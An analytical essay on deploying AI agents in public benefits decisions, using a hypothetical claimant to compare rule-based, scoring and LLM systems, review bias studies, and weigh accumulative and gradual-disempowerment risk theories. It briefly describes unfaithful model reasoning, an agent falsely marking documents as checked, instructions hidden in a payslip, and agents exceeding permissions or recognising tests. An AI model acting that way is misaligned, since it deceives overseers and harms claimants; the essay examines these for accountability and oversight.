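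The UAE government has moved quickly. It showed officials the first public-service agents at a retreat in Abu Dhabi, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. In November the Cabinet approved a strategy, and two days later the government named 17 partners that will supply technology. Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* lists the strategy's main targets, which include training 80,000 employees, halving the time that government operations take, and improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent. The last target presumably means fewer errors or a higher score on some scale, since an office that is already right 95 per cent of the time cannot be right 90 per cent more often. None of the listed targets concerns wrongful refusals or the time it takes to correct them.

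Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the plan reckless. They expect agents to spread errors faster, make the causes harder to trace and leave citizens to prove their innocence. Their evidence comes from older systems, including Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal, so it cannot show how often agents will fail. Their criticism of the incentives is stronger, because a ministry that expects its government to judge it on speed of adoption has a reason to automate a service before its appeals process works.

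### One claim, three kinds of software

Suppose Ana, a home carer, claims an income supplement for March. People who earn up to €1,200 a month qualify, and she earned €900. Her employer reported February's pay late, so the government's record for March shows €1,800. She declares the correct amount and attaches her payslips.

If the agency uses a written rule, the program compares €1,800 with €1,200 and refuses the claim. It does the same to everyone whose employer made that mistake. But the letter can state both figures, so Ana can see what is wrong, and the program will grant the claim as soon as an officer corrects the record.

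Now suppose that the agency uses a scoring model and holds back any payment with an estimated fraud risk of 50 per cent or more. A very simple model might calculate

s = −3 + 2m + 1.2a

where m is 1 if declared and recorded earnings differ, and a is 1 if the person has moved home in the past year. Ana moved in January, so s is 0.2, which logistic regression turns into a risk of 55 per cent. With the correct record, s would be −1.8 and her risk 14 per cent, and the agency would have paid her. Her letter may mention "risk factors". Even if it names both, she has no way to argue with the 1.2 points for moving home, because that weight comes from other people's cases.

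An LLM agent gets the whole file, with permission to write to claimants, update the record and recommend a decision. It may do better than either older system because it can read the payslips, notice that one payment belongs to February, and ask the employer to correct the entry. But it may instead wrongly write "claimant under-reported earnings" in the case summary, ask for bank statements, and then overlook Ana's photograph of them. A second agent reads the summary but not the payslips, and recommends refusal. Its fluent, page-long reasons then go to an officer with forty cases to approve that afternoon.

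If each of eight steps has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious error, independently of the others, and no later step catches it, the chance that the recommendation contains at least one is

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15 per cent.

| | Written rule | Scoring model | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an expert with access can inspect | The whole rule and the recorded facts | The weights, the training data and error rates by group | Instructions, documents, model version and a log of actions, but no readable rule |
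| How an error spreads | To every case that fits the rule | To people who resemble past cases | From step to step within a case, and to other offices that use the same model |
| What reasons the claimant gets | The rule and the figures | A list of factors, at best | A full explanation that may not match what produced the result |
| Who can correct the outcome | An officer, by fixing the record | An officer, by overriding the score | An officer, by reopening the case and undoing what the agent did |
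| Who can prevent a repeat | The agency's programmers | Whoever retrains the model | The agency, through instructions and permissions; usually only the developer can change the model |

The agent's explanation is a particular problem because it looks like the most informative of the three. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, changed its answer to follow a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better. Still, Ana's lawyer should treat the agent's reasons as claims to check against the payslips, and the agency should have to supply the payslips, the log and the instructions along with those reasons.

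### Tests of bias and consistency

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models as recruiters. It used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, with four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a candidate a telephone interview.

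The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones. An earlier field experiment found a slightly smaller gap, 1.6 points, among large American employers. The 13 newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender gaps favoured women, one by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

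Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across generations, but the older generation is a single model. They also turned off reasoning in some newer models and allowed only one-word answers, whereas an employer might ask for a ranking with reasons.

Averages also hide many of the changes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two otherwise identical candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15 per cent of the total. Its net gap of 3.01 points means it favoured the Black-sounding name in about 2,180 of them and the white-sounding name in about 1,460. An audit that reported only the average would miss most of these differences, and a model with no average gap could still reject many people because of their names.

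Other experiments suggest that the wording and layout of the task matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test by David Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. The models also chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5 per cent of the time. The same review describes a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when it assessed candidates. An employer that changes the model, the instructions or the order of the applications may therefore change who gets an interview. New York City requires one bias audit a year, which is too infrequent for software like this.

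For public services, the most realistic experiment concerns homelessness. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, used assessments of people who sought help in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. They ran the models on their own computers to keep the records confidential. Because models are unreliable at ranking a long list directly, the researchers asked them to compare two households at a time. They then combined the answers with a method related to a standard model of contests, in which each household i has a strength θᵢ and comes out ahead of household j with probability

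θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

A household with a strength of 3 would win three-quarters of its comparisons with a household of strength 1. Two hundred households form 19,900 possible pairs, and the researchers' method would sample about 40 per cent of them.

The rankings differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the scores that the city's services used. They were also worse than those scores at predicting caseworkers' decisions. Disagreement with the scores is not necessarily a fault, since critics say the main questionnaire is biased and oversimplifies people's needs. Disagreement between runs is harder to defend, because a family's place in long-term housing should not depend on which run the agency happens to use. The agency could average many runs to make the ranking more stable, but this would not make it correct.

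In a simpler test with ten pairs of households, Pokharel and colleagues found that the models' choices broadly resembled those of members of the public. An official who tried a few examples might therefore find the answers sensible and never discover how unstable the full ranking was.

People can be inconsistent as well. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared experts and language models on disability certification. The experts granted benefits slightly more often, but neither group's decisions were significantly related to the applicant's rated level of functioning. The models still scored much higher on a measure of intellectual humility, averaging 41 against the experts' 29. A modest tone is therefore no evidence that a decision is sound, and keeping a human decision-maker is not enough to ensure that it is.

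### Which methods carry over?

Each of the older fields has methods that would help with Ana's case, and each method leaves something out.

| Method | Use on a benefits agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test (frontier work) | Check whether it can spot a payment in the wrong month | Whether officers correct its mistakes |
| Red-teaming (frontier work) | Try to trick it with instructions hidden in a document, or push it beyond its permissions | How often ordinary claimants suffer |
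| Impact assessment (decision systems) | Establish who would lose income, and whether to use an agent at all | Failures that nobody imagined |
| Audit (decision systems) | Submit matched claims and compare results, after every change of model | Why one person's claim failed |
| Appeal (decision systems) | Let Ana show her payslips to someone who can pay her | People who never appeal |
| Hazard analysis (safety engineering) | Trace each route by which an eligible person could lose income, and block it | Hazards that are not on the list |

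Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is new to most benefits offices. An agent might follow an instruction hidden in a payslip, which a debt calculator cannot do. A benefits agency would face two problems that François and colleagues list among the main gaps in AI safety: defences against such attacks are limited, and the communities most affected by AI have too few ways to take part.

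Hazard analysis suits this work because it starts from the harm. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) criticises AI researchers for treating a system as safe when it does what people intended, a test that Robodebt's calculator would have passed. She distinguishes a system requirement, which states what the software should do, from a safety requirement, which limits the harm it may cause while doing it. For Ana's agency, a system requirement might be that the agent asks for evidence when two records disagree. A safety requirement might be that nobody's payment stops until an officer has spoken to the claimant and looked at the evidence.

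Khlaaf warns against using engineering methods designed for hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software usually fails because of its design, so it fails again whenever the same conditions return. Using a second copy of the same agent to check the first would therefore give little protection.

She also recommends defining an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. General-purpose models come without one, and she argues that this makes their overall safety impossible to assess. An agency can set the limits itself, for example by allowing the agent to handle only new claims, in two languages, from people with one employer, and sending everything else to staff. But a claimant with two jobs may appear to have only one, so the agency also needs to check a random sample of the cases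 that the agent treated as simple.

### From many small decisions to a loss of control

Two theories connect failures like these with catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system takes over abruptly, with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative path, many AI systems cause local damage. The damage spreads through connected parts of society, such as markets and governments, and the problems make one another worse. Each crisis leaves society less able to deal with the next, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

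Her illustration is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, and people who no longer trust their institutions or each other fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Decisions about individuals contribute mainly through discriminatory profiling and lost trust, which weaken the society but do not bring it down by themselves.

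Whether damage accumulates depends on repair. Suppose that a society starts with 100 units of resilience, loses d units a year and restores r. After T years it has

100 − T(d − r)

units left. If it loses six a year and restores four, it has 60 left after 20 years. If it restores six, it still has 100. Kasirzadeh's theory requires damage to outrun repair for a long time, and repair to get harder as the damage mounts.

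The weakest step is the last one, from a fragile society to an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by saying that the modern world is much more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that a shock can spread than that it would do permanent damage.

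*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a different route, in which people gradually lose influence without a collapse or a rebellious AI. Governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. As AI does more of this work, people lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence politics and culture, and governments whose tax revenue comes from AI have less reason to listen to voters. Eventually people may still vote but be unable to change anything important, or even to secure what they need to survive.

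Officials who make decisions about individuals apply the law with some discretion, and they can refuse an order they consider wrong. A government that replaces them with AI agents gets more consistent service, but it also gains control by removing thousands of people who might object. Kulveit and colleagues list this added control among the reasons states will automate, along with lower costs and competition with other countries.

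Their comparison with oil states, which can neglect their citizens because they don't rely on them for taxes, makes the mechanism plausible but not the outcome inevitable. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, although it still depends on its people's work and taxes.

The weakest step in this theory is the inference that once people are less needed, they will be unable to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may fail to coordinate because countries and companies that hold back will lose to those that don't. This is a serious argument about armies and industries, but it applies poorly to benefits offices. If a country had a million contested decisions a year and an officer spent two hours on each, it would need about 1,200 full-time staff. Employing them would not cause the country to fall behind its rivals. Voters could keep this part of government in human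 hands at a modest cost, though this would not protect their jobs or their influence over the economy.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries, but Jedlička is right that organised resistance has almost no power in either account. Lawyers, journalists and courts eventually stopped Robodebt and the Dutch repayments, but it took them years, and they would have far more to fight if a government delegated hundreds of kinds of decision at once. Jedlička does not expect resistance to make the future calm, and he thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

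### What a joint agenda would require

Kasirzadeh proposes two layers of oversight. Bodies in each sector would watch for accumulating harm and share what they found, while a central authority would supervise the development of the most advanced models. Schonander and MacCarthy want a similar pair of federal laws in the United States. In practice, duties on every system that makes decisions about people would depend on how the system affects them, and duties on model developers would depend on what their models can do.

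Ana's agency would come under the first set of duties whatever software it used. It would have to assess the possible harm, keep records, test matched claims and give her a real appeal. If it used an agent built on a frontier model, the developer would also have to test whether the model follows hidden instructions, exceeds its permissions or conceals its mistakes, and tell the agency when a new version behaves differently.

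The main gain from joining the two sets of duties would be shared information. Suppose the agency's log shows an agent marking documents as checked when it never opened them. The agency then has a reason to reopen claims, and the developer has evidence of deceptive behaviour in real use, which is hard to get from a laboratory test that the model may recognise as a test. A developer that finds such behaviour should also warn every office that relies on the model. Neither set of duties would achieve this exchange unless the law required the reports and someone had the job of reading them.

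Better testing would not address every concern. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one gradual route from the spread of capable AI to people losing their jobs and being unable to afford to live. It concludes that much of the work on this risk has to address how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight to be mostly stopgaps, because the more such rules cost, the harder organisations will try to get around them. Cursory review, such as an officer approving forty recommendations in an afternoon, may already satisfy these rules.

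The two halves also conflict over secrecy. A developer has good reason not to publish the attacks that worked on its model, since criminals could copy them. But a claimant needs to know whether the weaknesses behind those attacks affected her case. The law could let independent experts and judges examine the results in confidence, though most claimants cannot afford an expert, so the state would have to provide one.

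Competition for staff would be strongest over engineers who can test agents. Suppose a regulator employs ten of them, and so has 120 engineer-months a year. Testing a new frontier model takes eight engineers three months, and auditing a benefits agent takes four engineers six months, so each job uses 24 engineer-months. If developers release four models in a year, the regulator has time for one audit, and if they release five, it has time for none. The audit is more likely to be postponed, because model releases come with deadlines and press coverage, while the benefits agent will still be in use next year.

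Shared tools would ease the shortage, because a test for hidden instructions can serve both jobs. But caseworkers and welfare lawyers can't trade places with engineers, and all of their salaries may come from the same budget. A legislature that wants both kinds of protection would have to fund each separately, or the regulator will have to choose between them every time a new model comes out.
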